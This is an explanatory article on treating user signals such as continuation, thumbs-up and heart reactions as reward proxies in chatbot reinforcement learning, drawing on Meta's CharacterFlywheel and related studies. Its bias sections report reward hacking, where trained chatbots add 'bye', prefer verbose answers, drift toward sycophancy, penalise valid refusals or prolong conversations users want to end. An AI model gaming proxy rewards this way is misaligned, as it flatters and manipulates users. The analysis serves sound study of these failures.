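# User feedback signals such as continuation rate and thumbs-up as proxies for preference in online reinforcement learning

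## The signals, the models trained on them, and where they enter training

A user feedback signal is a recorded action that a person takes after a chatbot responds, such as writing another message, tapping a thumbs-up, asking for a new answer or leaving. Companies treat these signals as proxies for preference, the judgment that one response is better than another, because they cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people who use the product. The older method is to pay annotators to compare pairs of responses.

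Developers can use either kind of data to build a reward model, which gives a response a numerical score, and then train the chatbot towards higher scores by reinforcement learning. The training is "online" when the chatbot generates fresh responses as it trains and the reward model scores them, so live users need not supply the reward. Two teams at Meta have come to different conclusions about whether online reinforcement learning can safely maximise thumbs-ups or replies.

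### What a company records after a response

Suppose a user asks a cooking character what to do with leftover rice, and the character suggests fried rice with egg. The user might reply two minutes later, put a heart on the message, tap a thumbs-down, type a complaint or put the phone away. The log contains the conversation so far, the character's response, and a yes or no for each action the company tracks. In *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes how Meta trains the models behind its social chat characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) list five signals they tried. For each signal, they trained a model to predict the probability of the action, written p(...).

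| Model | User action after the response | Reading by Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| p(continue) | Continues the conversation within ten minutes | The response was engaging enough to prompt more |
| p(love) | Adds a "love" emoji | Strong approval, emotional resonance |
| p(thumb up) | Adds a thumbs-up emoji | The response was helpful or accurate |
| p(thumb down) | Adds a thumbs-down emoji | The response was poor, inaccurate or unhelpful |
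| p(feedback) | Writes explicit feedback on the response | The response needs improvement |

Some of these signals are much more common than others. Every response gets a continuation label, because the user either writes again within ten minutes or does not, but reactions are rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another Meta paper, reports that about 0.1% of messages from the company's general assistant, Meta AI, received a heart.

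Other teams have used different user actions as signals. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a 2023 paper on the Chai chat platform, used models that predict whether the conversation continues and whether the user "retries" (asks for a different answer). *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) took its labels from users' next messages, including their sentiment, and described all such labels as "coarse proxy" measures of quality. For example, a user may reply only to criticize the bot.

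The term "implicit feedback" is confusing because its meaning has changed. Research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, distinguished what people state (explicit feedback) from what their behaviour suggests (implicit feedback). *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, classed star ratings and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of the TiVo television recorder as explicit, and purchases, browsing and viewing habits as implicit. By that standard, continuation is the only implicit signal of the five in the table. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) still used this distinction for chatbots, counting manual votes as explicit feedback and cues such as sentiment as implicit. Han and colleagues, by contrast, call heart reactions implicit because users give them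 in ordinary use, with no annotator following guidelines.

The newer usage makes some sense. Hu and colleagues listed the lack of reliable negatives among the main difficulties of implicit data, since someone who never watched a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it. They gave such cases low confidence. Most of the data used to predict thumbs-up has the same weakness, even though the tap itself is deliberate and so explicit in the old sense. The model also needs examples without a thumbs-up, and a satisfied user who never taps anything is recorded as a "no". The neutral term "user signal" covers all of these actions without classifying them as explicit or implicit.

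### Two kinds of reward model

A preference model learns from comparisons. An annotator sees one conversation with two candidate responses and picks the better one. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that each response has a hidden score and that the gap between the scores determines how likely the annotator is to choose one over the other. Write x for the conversation, and A and B for the two responses:

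P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. In training, developers adjust the model r so that the responses that annotators chose get higher scores than the ones they rejected. They do so by minimising this loss:

Preference loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

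This form is called pointwise because the model scores each response separately. In the pairwise form, the model reads both responses together and outputs a single number indicating which is better. Nie and colleagues trained both models. They used the pointwise scores to guide reinforcement learning and both models for evaluation. They reasoned that a flaw in one model is less likely to mislead them if they also evaluate with the other.

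A user signal model is a plain yes-or-no classifier. It reads the conversation and the one response that the user saw, outputs a number u(x, y), and σ turns that number into the probability of the action. With s = 1 if the user took the action and s = 0 otherwise, the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

Signal loss = −[s · log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u(x, y)))]

The loss is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong. If it gives a thumbs-up a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1 when the user taps it and about 2.3 when the user does not.

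The two formulas look alike, and the architecture can be nearly identical, a language model whose output layer is replaced by one that gives a single number. The important difference in the data is that a preference example has two responses to the same prompt, while a signal example has one response and a label. Nobody observes what the user would have done after a different response.

Adding 5 to the preference score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the difference between any two of them, so it doesn't change the preference loss either. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics, that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Any part of the score that depends only on the conversation, and not on the response, therefore cancels out of the preference loss, but it remains in the signal loss.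 If some conversations attract more thumbs-up than others whatever the chatbot writes, the classifier can lower its loss by recognising those conversations, without learning anything about good responses.

The cancellation also makes preference scores hard to compare across prompts, because the preference loss never compares responses to different prompts. Nie and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to find difficult prompts by selecting those with the lowest average scores. Longer conversations scored systematically lower, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

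The two models also differ in whose opinions they are trained to predict. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their judgments may not match the priorities of everyday users, which is the best reason for using signals. Nie and colleagues argue for annotators because signal data stays noisy even after heavy filtering, while a team can control the quality and composition of preference data. For example, they filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model would not learn to treat those features as signs of quality. The last version of their preference model for which they report accuracy agreed with the annotators on only 74.6% of pairs from pre-written conversations and 65.0% of pairs from live annotation chats, compared with 50% for guessing.

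Han and colleagues trained a classifier, P[Love], to predict the probability that a response receives a heart. At the natural rate, only about a thousand of its one million training examples would have been positive, so they oversampled hearts to 10% of the set. A classifier trained on such a mixture will overstate the true rate unless corrected, though the oversampling need not change how it ranks responses.

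### From a score to a trained chatbot

Training starts from a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers first apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good responses from example conversations word by word. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the next stage instead works on whole responses and teaches the model which ones are better and which to avoid.

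In that later stage the language model goes by the name of "policy", a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. One step of online reinforcement learning runs as follows:

1. The developers take a prompt, which may be a logged conversation cut off just before a response.
2. The current policy generates one or more new responses to it.
3. The reward model scores them.
4. An algorithm changes the policy so that high-scored responses become more likely and low-scored ones less likely.

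The process then repeats thousands of times, each time starting from the policy that the previous repetition produced. Users don't see the responses in this loop, so they can't react badly if the reward model overrates some habit, such as a cheerful sign-off. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

The standard precaution is to subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The quantity to maximise becomes:

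average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the policy generates, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two are identical. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Nie and colleagues also use a KL penalty, but their reference is a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints. Because this reference shifts during training, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves in total.

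Rejection sampling, or best-of-n, is a simpler way to use a score. The model generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. They can show it to the user or add it to the examples for supervised fine-tuning. They use the score only to choose among responses that some model has already produced. In CharacterFlywheel, the selected responses enter training at the fine-tuning stage, before any reinforcement learning.

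Developers have two main tools for finding out whether a new model is better than the old one. One is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's response, so 50% means no difference. The judge can be a person, a reward model, or a user signal model that scores both responses and picks the one with the higher score. A win rate from a reward model is easy to compute, but it reflects that model's mistakes, and it is least reliable for a policy that has just been trained against the same model.

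An A/B test measures behaviour directly by assigning users at random to the new model or the current one and comparing what they do. Nie and colleagues typically gave each group 10% of traffic and read the results after a week. They report two outcomes, both as a percentage lift over the current model. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user is active. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven contributes 3/7. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who are active at all, and their appendix gives total messages sent as an example. The two measures can move in opposite directions, since a model that attracts many people for one or two messages raises breadth and may lower depth.

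### Four places where a user signal can enter

A team that has a user signal can put it to four uses, and the risk differs a good deal between them.

- **Reward.** The signal model scores responses during reinforcement learning, alone or in a weighted sum with other scores, and the policy trains to raise that score.
- **Selection of training examples.** The signal model helps to rank candidates in rejection sampling, and the policy then learns from the winners.
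- **Offline evaluation.** The signal model scores a finished model's responses before release, and the team uses the result to decide whether to ship.
- **A/B outcome.** No prediction is involved. The team counts real hearts, thumbs or replies in a live test.

Han and colleagues used the same signal in three of these ways. They used P[Love] as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety, and also used it to evaluate candidate models offline. In their A/B tests, they measured the rate of real hearts.

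Their method also makes it harder to separate reward from selection. At each step, the policy generated four responses, the training procedure picked one by its score, and the policy updated on that response. Training ran for around 10,000 steps with a KL penalty. Each step uses best-of-n selection, but the process as a whole is sustained optimisation, because each round samples from a policy that earlier rounds have already pushed towards higher scores. How strongly a procedure optimises a score depends on how many candidates it compares and how often it repeats, which the algorithm's name does not reliably indicate.

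When a team trains on a signal and then measures the same signal in a live A/B test, a gain shows that the training worked as intended, but not that users are better off. Continuation in CharacterFlywheel comes close to this case, because a user who writes again within ten minutes has sent one more message, and engagement depth counts things like messages sent.

### CharacterFlywheel and its finding

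The system that Nie and colleagues describe powers AI characters that people create, share and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. It is designed for social conversation, and its developers' stated goal is engagement, in both breadth and depth. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight language model, they built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. In each cycle, they collected recent conversations, had annotators rank and rewrite responses, retrained the reward models, retrained the chatbot, and tested it on live traffic.

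Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight post-launch versions as improvements in both breadth and depth, with best results of 8.8% and 19.4%. However, their appendix lists a breadth change of −0.38% for V8, the first of the eight. That is indistinguishable from zero, so six versions rose on both measures. The training method also does not account for every gain. V9 gained 1.73% in breadth, and its developers attribute 1.7% to the introduction of image generation.

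The main reward throughout was the preference model, trained on annotators' judgments of which response was more engaging. The paper is less clear about how the user signals were used. One passage describes a composite reward in which signal models supply auxiliary scores alongside the preference model, but later passages state that the team ultimately used only p(continue) and p(thumb up), and only to select data in rejection sampling.

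In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that the user signal models p(continue) and p(thumb up) correlated highly with their preference model and gave similar win rates between versions of the chatbot. But they judged user signal models unsuitable for direct optimisation in online reinforcement learning, because biases in the signals can lead to reward hacking. After one release, V12, failed, they kept the models as additional scores in rejection sampling.

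## Correlation studies of user signals and preference

CharacterFlywheel's evidence that p(continue) and p(thumb up) track preference is one sentence long. Besides the high correlation and similar win rates, Nie and colleagues report that the scores from both models trended upwards from V7 to V12. They give no correlation coefficient, sample size or plot. They also don't say whether they correlated the scores of individual responses or each model's average, a difference that matters a great deal.

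The upward trend is weak evidence because Meta had trained those versions against preference models. Training pushed the preference score up, and any score related to it would have risen too. Two quantities that both climb steadily over six versions will correlate at close to 1, even if they are unrelated. The range also includes V12, the failed release, in which engagement depth fell by 2.9%. If the predicted signals kept rising through V12, they rose while active users were chatting less.

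User signals and annotator preferences should still agree to some extent. A coherent response that stays in character pleases an annotator and makes a user more likely to write back, while a needless refusal does the opposite. Almost any two sensible measures of a chatbot will correlate because response quality affects both.

Two scores can also agree without either measuring quality well if both rise with something that has little to do with quality, such as response length. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which studied mouse movement and eye tracking as feedback on chatbot responses, found that response length strongly influenced user behavior. Length can influence annotators too, which is why Meta's team filtered out response pairs with very different lengths.

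### Three levels of correlation

"User signals correlate with preference" can mean three different things:

- **Model level.** Chatbots with a higher average preference score also have a higher average signal.
- **Conversation level.** Conversations in which users take the action more often also get better ratings.
- **Response level.** Given several possible responses to one prompt, both scores favour the same one.

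Model-level correlations tend to be the highest because averaging removes noise. Suppose that the preference score of each response is the chatbot's general quality plus some noise, and that its signal score is the same quality plus independent noise of the same size. If we average both scores over n prompts per chatbot, then:

correlation between the averages = V / (V + N/n)

V is the variance in quality between chatbots, and N is the variance of the noise in a single response. If N = 100 × V, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.01 with one response per chatbot and 0.99 with 10,000. But even with 10,000 responses, the scores agree only as often as chance on which of two responses from the same chatbot to the same prompt is better, because those responses differ only in noise.

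The invented numbers below show the same problem on a small scale. Three chatbots each write two responses to each of two prompts.

| Chatbot | Prompt | Preference scores of the two responses | Predicted thumbs-up for the two responses | Do both scores favour the same response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 and 2 | 8% and 12% | Yes |
| A | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12% and 8% | No |
| B | 1 | 4 and 5 | 22% and 18% | No |
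| B | 2 | 5 and 4 | 22% and 18% | Yes |
| C | 1 | 7 and 8 | 28% and 32% | Yes |
| C | 2 | 8 and 7 | 28% and 32% | No |

The chatbots' average preference scores are 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5, and their average predicted thumbs-up rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, so the model-level correlation is 1. The win rates also match, because every response from B beats every response from A on both scores. But for two responses from the same chatbot to the same prompt, the scores agree on which is better in three of six cases.

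Real win rates are closer to 50%, but judges with the same win rate can still disagree often. If two judges each prefer the new chatbot on 60% of prompts but decide independently, they have identical win rates but agree on only 52% of prompts (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The similar win rates that Nie and colleagues report are therefore compatible with a lot of disagreement about individual responses.

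Training depends on the response level. The CharacterFlywheel team settled on a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that generates several responses to one prompt and compares them with each other. In its standard form, it gives each response an "advantage", which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability:

advantage = (score − average score for this prompt) / standard deviation of scores for this prompt

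A factor that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally does not change their advantages, which depend only on the differences between those scores. The two scores in the table disagree on these differences. For chatbot A on prompt 2, the predicted thumbs-up rates give the first response an advantage of +1 and the second −1, while the preference scores give the opposite. Because the differences are divided by the standard deviation, predictions of 10.1% and 10.0% would also produce advantages of +1 and −1, so a tiny error in the signal model can have as much influence as a large real difference.

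Best-of-n selection also compares responses to the same prompt, so it requires a signal model that is accurate on individual responses. A model that ranks finished chatbots very well could still be useless for either purpose.

### Predicting how a new model will do

The best-documented model-level result comes from the other Meta team. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the company's assistant that had not been directly optimised for hearts and used P[Love] to score their responses to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of real hearts in A/B tests. Even with only ten data points, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99.

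Before any user sees a new model, the team can therefore use P[Love] to find out whether it will receive fewer hearts. But the 0.95 correlation is between predicted and actual hearts, and neither is a preference judgment. People who compared the responses side by side might still prefer the model with fewer hearts.

Han's team also had a helpfulness model trained on annotators' comparisons. Love generally correlated positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety, though they don't report how strongly. They add that their offline predictions worked for several other signals, but not all. Signals that don't depend much on the specific response, or that take a long time to appear, such as retention, are harder to model.

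CharacterFlywheel provides a little evidence connecting human preference to user behaviour at the model level. Before the public launch, annotators compared each new version with its predecessor and preferred the new one slightly more often, with win rates between 50.2% and 52.5%. The reward model's win rates for the same versions were higher, at 53.6% to 57.6%. Small A/B tests on V2, V3 and V4 all showed gains in engagement breadth and depth, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. Human preference and behaviour moved in the same direction, but three small and uncertain gains can't establish a correlation.

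### Conversations, ratings and return visits

Researchers compared behaviour with stated satisfaction well before large language models. Amazon's Alexa Prize was a competition in which users of its voice assistant talked to a randomly chosen chatbot and could rate the conversation out of five. Several teams used the data to study whether longer conversations get better ratings, and reached different conclusions.

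Studies of conversation length and user ratings reach different results partly because some compare chatbots and others compare individual conversations. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) compared competing chatbots and found that median duration and number of turns both correlated highly with ratings. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (2019) compared individual conversations with a single chatbot and found a correlation of only 0.18, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) found no relationship between length and rating.

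The relationship may also be nonlinear. Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, found that ratings of Stanford's chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, rose with the number of turns and then fell. They suggest that the chatbot had limited content, so people who talked to it for long enough stopped finding it novel. If that is right, a policy that maximised conversation length alone would eventually make users less satisfied.

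Some researchers concluded that conversation length was the better measure anyway. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* adopted it after finding a moderate correlation between length and the number of turns that contained positive feedback. Part of that correlation probably arises because longer conversations have more turns in which a user can give positive feedback. *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021) reported that its best model explained 86.2% of the variation in length but only 13.5% of the variation in ratings, and suggested that length could be the more reliable indicator of quality. However, the fact that length is easier to predict does not show that it measures quality better.

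Retention offers a longer view than a single conversation. Han and colleagues tested whether reactions on a user's first day predicted that the user would be active between days 8 and 14. They used a logistic regression that controlled for several covariates, including the number of first-day prompts and how often the user generated images. For each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of responses that received the reaction, the odds of retention changed as follows:

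| First-day signal | Odds ratio | A 30% chance of staying would become |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

All three results are statistically significant and in the expected direction. But 10 percentage points is a very large change when only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. Even if hearts caused retention, and the same relationship held for small changes, doubling the heart rate to 0.2% would raise the odds of retention by less than 0.1%. The regression also compares different people. Someone who gives hearts on the first day may simply be more enthusiastic about chatbots, and the covariates can only partly control for that. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of sentiment in software developers' prompts, points out that retention is a lagging signal that shows a user was dissatisfied but not why.

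P[Love] was also fairly good at predicting individual hearts. On 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example, its AUROC was 0.85, meaning it scored a random response that received a heart above a random one that didn't 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores correlated only weakly with response length (0.10), so it was not mainly rewarding long responses.

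However, the two responses in an AUROC comparison usually come from different conversations, so a classifier can score well without being able to tell which of two friendly farewells is better. The paper also doesn't report the number of hearts in the test set. At the natural rate, 5,000 responses would contain about five hearts, which would make the AUROC of 0.85 very imprecise.

Recent studies that ask users how satisfied they are have found weak links at this level. *How can we assess human-agent interactions* (2025) tried to predict users' satisfaction with AI agents that write software. Three conventional machine-learning models reached correlations of 0.24 to 0.29, and language models acting as judges reached 0.14 to 0.23. Although satisfaction was hard to predict for individual users, the study found a 5.86% difference in average satisfaction between agents running on two versions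 of Anthropic's Claude.

The most detailed recent comparison, *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), studies AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. It uses 6,589 queries from a commercial search engine and 554 from a laboratory study with 31 participants. In both settings, users rated the overview on a five-point scale, so their behavior could be compared with their ratings.

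Simple rules based on behaviour correlated weakly with satisfaction. A rule based on clicks and reworded queries had a correlation of 0.18 in the search logs and 0.23 in the laboratory. A rule based on reading time had correlations of 0.29 and 0.20. A language model given only the query and the overview had a correlation of 0.35 in the logs.

The same action can have opposite meanings. If someone clicks on a search result and reads it for more than 30 seconds, the overview may have failed to answer the question, or it may have made the person curious about something else. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model interpret each action in context before predicting a rating. After further training, this method reached a correlation of 0.46 in the search logs, the best result in the study. Without that training, removing the behaviour data lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35 in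 the logs and from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory.

Behaviour therefore contains information about satisfaction, but extracting it requires knowing why the person acted. A model like p(continue) is trained on a label that is the same whether the user wrote back out of interest or frustration. The comparison is imperfect, since clicking away from a search summary is quite different from replying to a character. Even the best method explained only about a fifth of the variation in ratings.

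### Choosing between two responses

Han's team used a toy dataset to test whether yes-or-no labels can teach a model to choose between responses. They were worried about credit assignment, because if a user reacts at the end of a long conversation, the classifier can't easily determine whether the last response or something earlier caused the reaction.

In one study, researchers used Anthropic's public Helpful dataset, which pairs a response that an annotator accepted with one they rejected. The researchers randomly deleted one response from each pair and labelled the other 1 if it had been accepted and 0 if it had been rejected. They trained a classifier on these single responses, then used it to pick the better response in complete pairs. Its accuracy was only about 3% lower than that of a standard preference model trained on complete pairs. The gap shrank with more data and became marginal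 beyond 100,000 examples.

This is good evidence that the lack of pairs is not in itself a serious obstacle, but the experiment leaves out the hardest part of learning from real users. Because the researchers deleted responses at random, every conversation had the same 50% chance of producing a positive label. A model therefore could not predict labels by recognising which conversations attract positive ones, as it can with real thumbs-up data. The annotators who labelled the toy dataset had also seen both responses, whereas a user who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one. The 3% is better understood as the loss from using unpaired data under favourable conditions.

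Preference models are also unreliable at judging individual responses, so a user signal that agrees with one may not agree with people. Nie and colleagues tested their November 2024 preference model on the next batch of annotations before training on it. The model picked the annotators' choice in 61.9% of pairs from pre-written conversations and 54.6% of pairs from live chats.

Annotators also often disagree with each other. In a separate experiment, three people judged each pair. A preference model trained on unanimous judgments matched the label of one randomly chosen annotator 59.0% of the time, the same as an untrained baseline. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. A user signal model that agreed with single annotators 58% of the time would therefore be nearly as accurate as the preference model on the same test, even though it would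 look almost useless.

A direct test would be fairly easy. Meta could run p(continue) and p(thumb up) on pairs where all the annotators agreed, count how often each model scores the preferred response higher, and compare the results with the preference model's 70.9%. Neither Meta paper reports such a figure for its user signal models.

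## What a thumbs-up or a reply records

People tap thumbs-up for many reasons besides the quality of the response. A classifier trained on those taps learns whatever predicts them, which can include the topic, the user's mood and whether the conversation is about to end. Nie and colleagues describe four such biases, which are their main reason for not optimising user signals directly. They explain each in a sentence or two but don't report how large it is.

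### Four biases in the labels

**Delayed feedback.** Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a birthday dinner menu. The chatbot asks how many guests are coming and whether any are vegetarian, then uses the answers to write a menu, which gets a thumbs-up. The question improved the menu, but it enters the training data as a response without a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up on early clarifying responses and react to the final concrete answer. As a result, their thumbs-up models favoured verbose responses over clarifying questions, and a chatbot trained on such a score would learn to guess the number of guests instead of asking.

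**Ending bias.** Users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is saying things like "have a good night". Someone who got help with a visa form may give a thumbs-up to "Good luck with the application!" and leave the paragraph that solved the problem unmarked. Nie and colleagues connect this to sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests), which OpenAI had found in a version of ChatGPT. The connection is fairly loose, since a polite goodbye misleads nobody, but in both cases a classifier can learn to predict approval from warm words, whatever else the response contains.

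For p(continue), these two biases are reversed. A clarifying question invites a reply, so it will tend to get a positive label. The last response in a conversation always gets a negative label, even if the user left because that response answered the question perfectly.

The ratio of positive to negative labels varies a lot between kinds of task. Nie and colleagues give romantic role-play and image generation as examples. A classifier can therefore predict labels fairly well just by recognising the task. Suppose a log contains 1,000 responses from task A, where 20% get a thumbs-up, and 1,000 from task B, where 2% do. A classifier given only the name of the task would score every A response above every B response.

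The table covers every pairing of a response that got a thumbs-up with one that didn't. For the AUROC, a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

| Response with a thumbs-up | Response without one | Pairs | Classifier's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A (200) | Task B (980) | 196,000 | Correct |
| Task A (200) | Task A (800) | 160,000 | Tie |
| Task B (20) | Task B (980) | 19,600 | Tie |
| Task B (20) | Task A (800) | 16,000 | Wrong |

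AUROC = (196,000 + 179,600 / 2) / 391,600 ≈ 0.73

This classifier doesn't use the response as input, so it gives any two responses to the same prompt the same score. Its AUROC of 0.73 would still look respectable in a report. Computing the AUROC separately for each task would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.5 for both tasks.

Earlier turns can confound a classifier that predicts thumbs-ups. Suppose a user has spent twenty minutes on a detective story with a character and has twice written "this is brilliant". The next response is dull, but the classifier still predicts a thumbs-up because the user was so happy earlier. Nie and colleagues found that their models relied too heavily on sentiment and signs of satisfaction in earlier turns, and too little on the quality of the last response.

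Some of these biases are more dangerous than others in reinforcement learning. The task and the user's earlier mood tend to affect the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, so they don't change the advantages. A classifier that has learned only these influences is useless for training, but it doesn't push the chatbot in any particular direction.

Problems arise when a response can imitate a popular task. If romantic role-play were task A, and the classifier recognised it partly by pet names, adding "darling" to a homework answer could raise its score. Delayed feedback and ending bias have a more direct effect because they favour certain kinds of response, such as long answers and goodbyes.

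### What the hearts recorded

Han and colleagues, the other Meta team, studied hearts given to messages from the company's general assistant. They found that 0.1% of messages received a heart, that these messages clustered in AI bonding, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave a heart to end a conversation on a positive emotional note. In the training data for their classifier, P[Love], messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

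If the average message has a 0.1% chance of receiving a heart, a message with "bye" has about twice that, 0.2%, so 998 out of 1,000 goodbyes receive no heart. But because the word helps the classifier predict hearts, training still favors using it, and chatbots trained on P[Love] did start saying "bye" more often.

P[Love] also sometimes penalised valid refusals. Users rarely react warmly to a refusal, even a justified one. Han and colleagues read through the data and found that users also gave hearts to factual answers they seemed to think were correct, but P[Love] was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that the classifier was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

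Han's team chose hearts partly because the sentiment is unambiguous, but a heart doesn't show what the user is reacting to. It might be the last message, the whole conversation or good news they have just shared with the chatbot.

Ending bias is the best supported of the four, because two teams found it using different reactions in different products. Both teams work at Meta, though, and the only measurement of its size in either paper is the doubled rate for "bye".

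### Who reacts, and what silence means

Most user signal models treat the absence of a reaction as a negative example. Checking how reasonable this is requires judging the responses that users ignored. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022. Adults in the United States could talk to it, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to any message, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down.

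Over about three and a half months, 31% of users gave feedback, and 19% of conversations contained at least one reaction. Xu and colleagues then had three crowdworkers rate each message in a sample as good or bad, and took the majority verdict.

| User's feedback | Messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
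| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

Most of the messages that users ignored were good. If the sampled messages are representative, we can apply these percentages to the whole deployment and estimate how often good and bad messages received each reaction:

- **Thumbs-up:** about 2.0% of good messages and 1.1% of bad ones.
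- **Thumbs-down:** about 1.2% of good messages and 5.8% of bad ones.

About 98% of good messages got no thumbs-up, so treating a missing thumbs-up as a negative label will mislabel nearly all of them. A good message was only about twice as likely as a bad one to get a thumbs-up, the same ratio Han's team found for "bye" and hearts. The two ratios come from different products, but they suggest that a superficial feature can predict approval about as well as quality does.

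The thumbs-down was more informative than the thumbs-up, since bad messages were nearly five times as likely as good ones to get it. It may have been much more common on BlenderBot 3 than it is elsewhere, because the site invited people to help improve a research system.

Users may also say nothing about an error. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked at 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot dataset in which earlier researchers had marked 48 errors. Users had given feedback only 11 times. They may not have noticed the other errors, or may not have thought them worth mentioning.

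The people who react are also an unusual group. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of BlenderBot 3 conversations as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. Users in these conversations gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of the chatbot's messages, compared with 2.6% in standard conversations. Crowdworkers agreed with 81% of those thumbs-ups, compared with 92% in standard conversations.

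Sometimes people approve of a response because it is harmful. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied written feedback in public chat logs from LMSYS, where people mostly come to test and compare chatbots, and WildChat, where they mostly want help with everyday tasks. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. The researchers read examples and found users praising the chatbot for not refusing inappropriate requests.

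In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality of any group, which suggests that users were praising good answers to clear, challenging requests. In LMSYS they had the lowest, and many came from people who were trying to "jailbreak" the chatbot (talk it out of its safety rules) and used praise to encourage it. These comparisons are rough because a language model sorted the messages, and in a hand-labelled sample only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback. But they suggest that praise can mean different things on sites with different users.

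Liu and colleagues did not find that refusals were more common before negative feedback, which seems to conflict with the penalty Han's team saw. But refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group, so a sample of 1,000 contained at most about thirty, too few to detect a moderate difference.

### Why people write again

Continuation avoids the problem of silence, since every response gets a label. But people write again for many reasons, and some of them are complaints. In their 2024 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 LMSYS conversations and found 101 cases in which a user's message contained feedback on the previous response:

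| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and explained how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without explaining | 13 |
| Gave positive feedback | 9 |

If all of these messages arrived within ten minutes, every one would count as a success under p(continue). Even excluding requests for clarification, which often mean the response was on the right track, 68 of the 101 cases show that the chatbot got something wrong or failed to understand.

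Don-Yehiya's team used a language model to extract feedback from a million conversations, and the model found about 15 negative cases for each positive one. The team finds this unsurprising, because correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer, while thanking it achieves little. In a test sample, only 43% of the cases the model found matched a human annotator's, but the annotator's cases were similarly skewed toward negative feedback.

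Many replies contain no feedback and simply continue the conversation, so complaints may not be the majority. LMSYS also attracts people who want to test chatbots, and they may be more likely to point out errors than people chatting with a character on Instagram. In social chat, even a long argument can be a good sign, because the user may be enjoying it.

Goodbyes are a harder case. Suppose a user writes "I should go to bed", and the character can reply either "Good night!" or "Wait, I haven't told you what happened to the cat". The second reply is more likely to get another message, so p(continue) should score it higher, even if the user would rather go to sleep. An A/B test that counts messages would also record the extra message as a gain. Someone would have to ask the user the next morning whether they welcomed it.

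### Approval and users' interests

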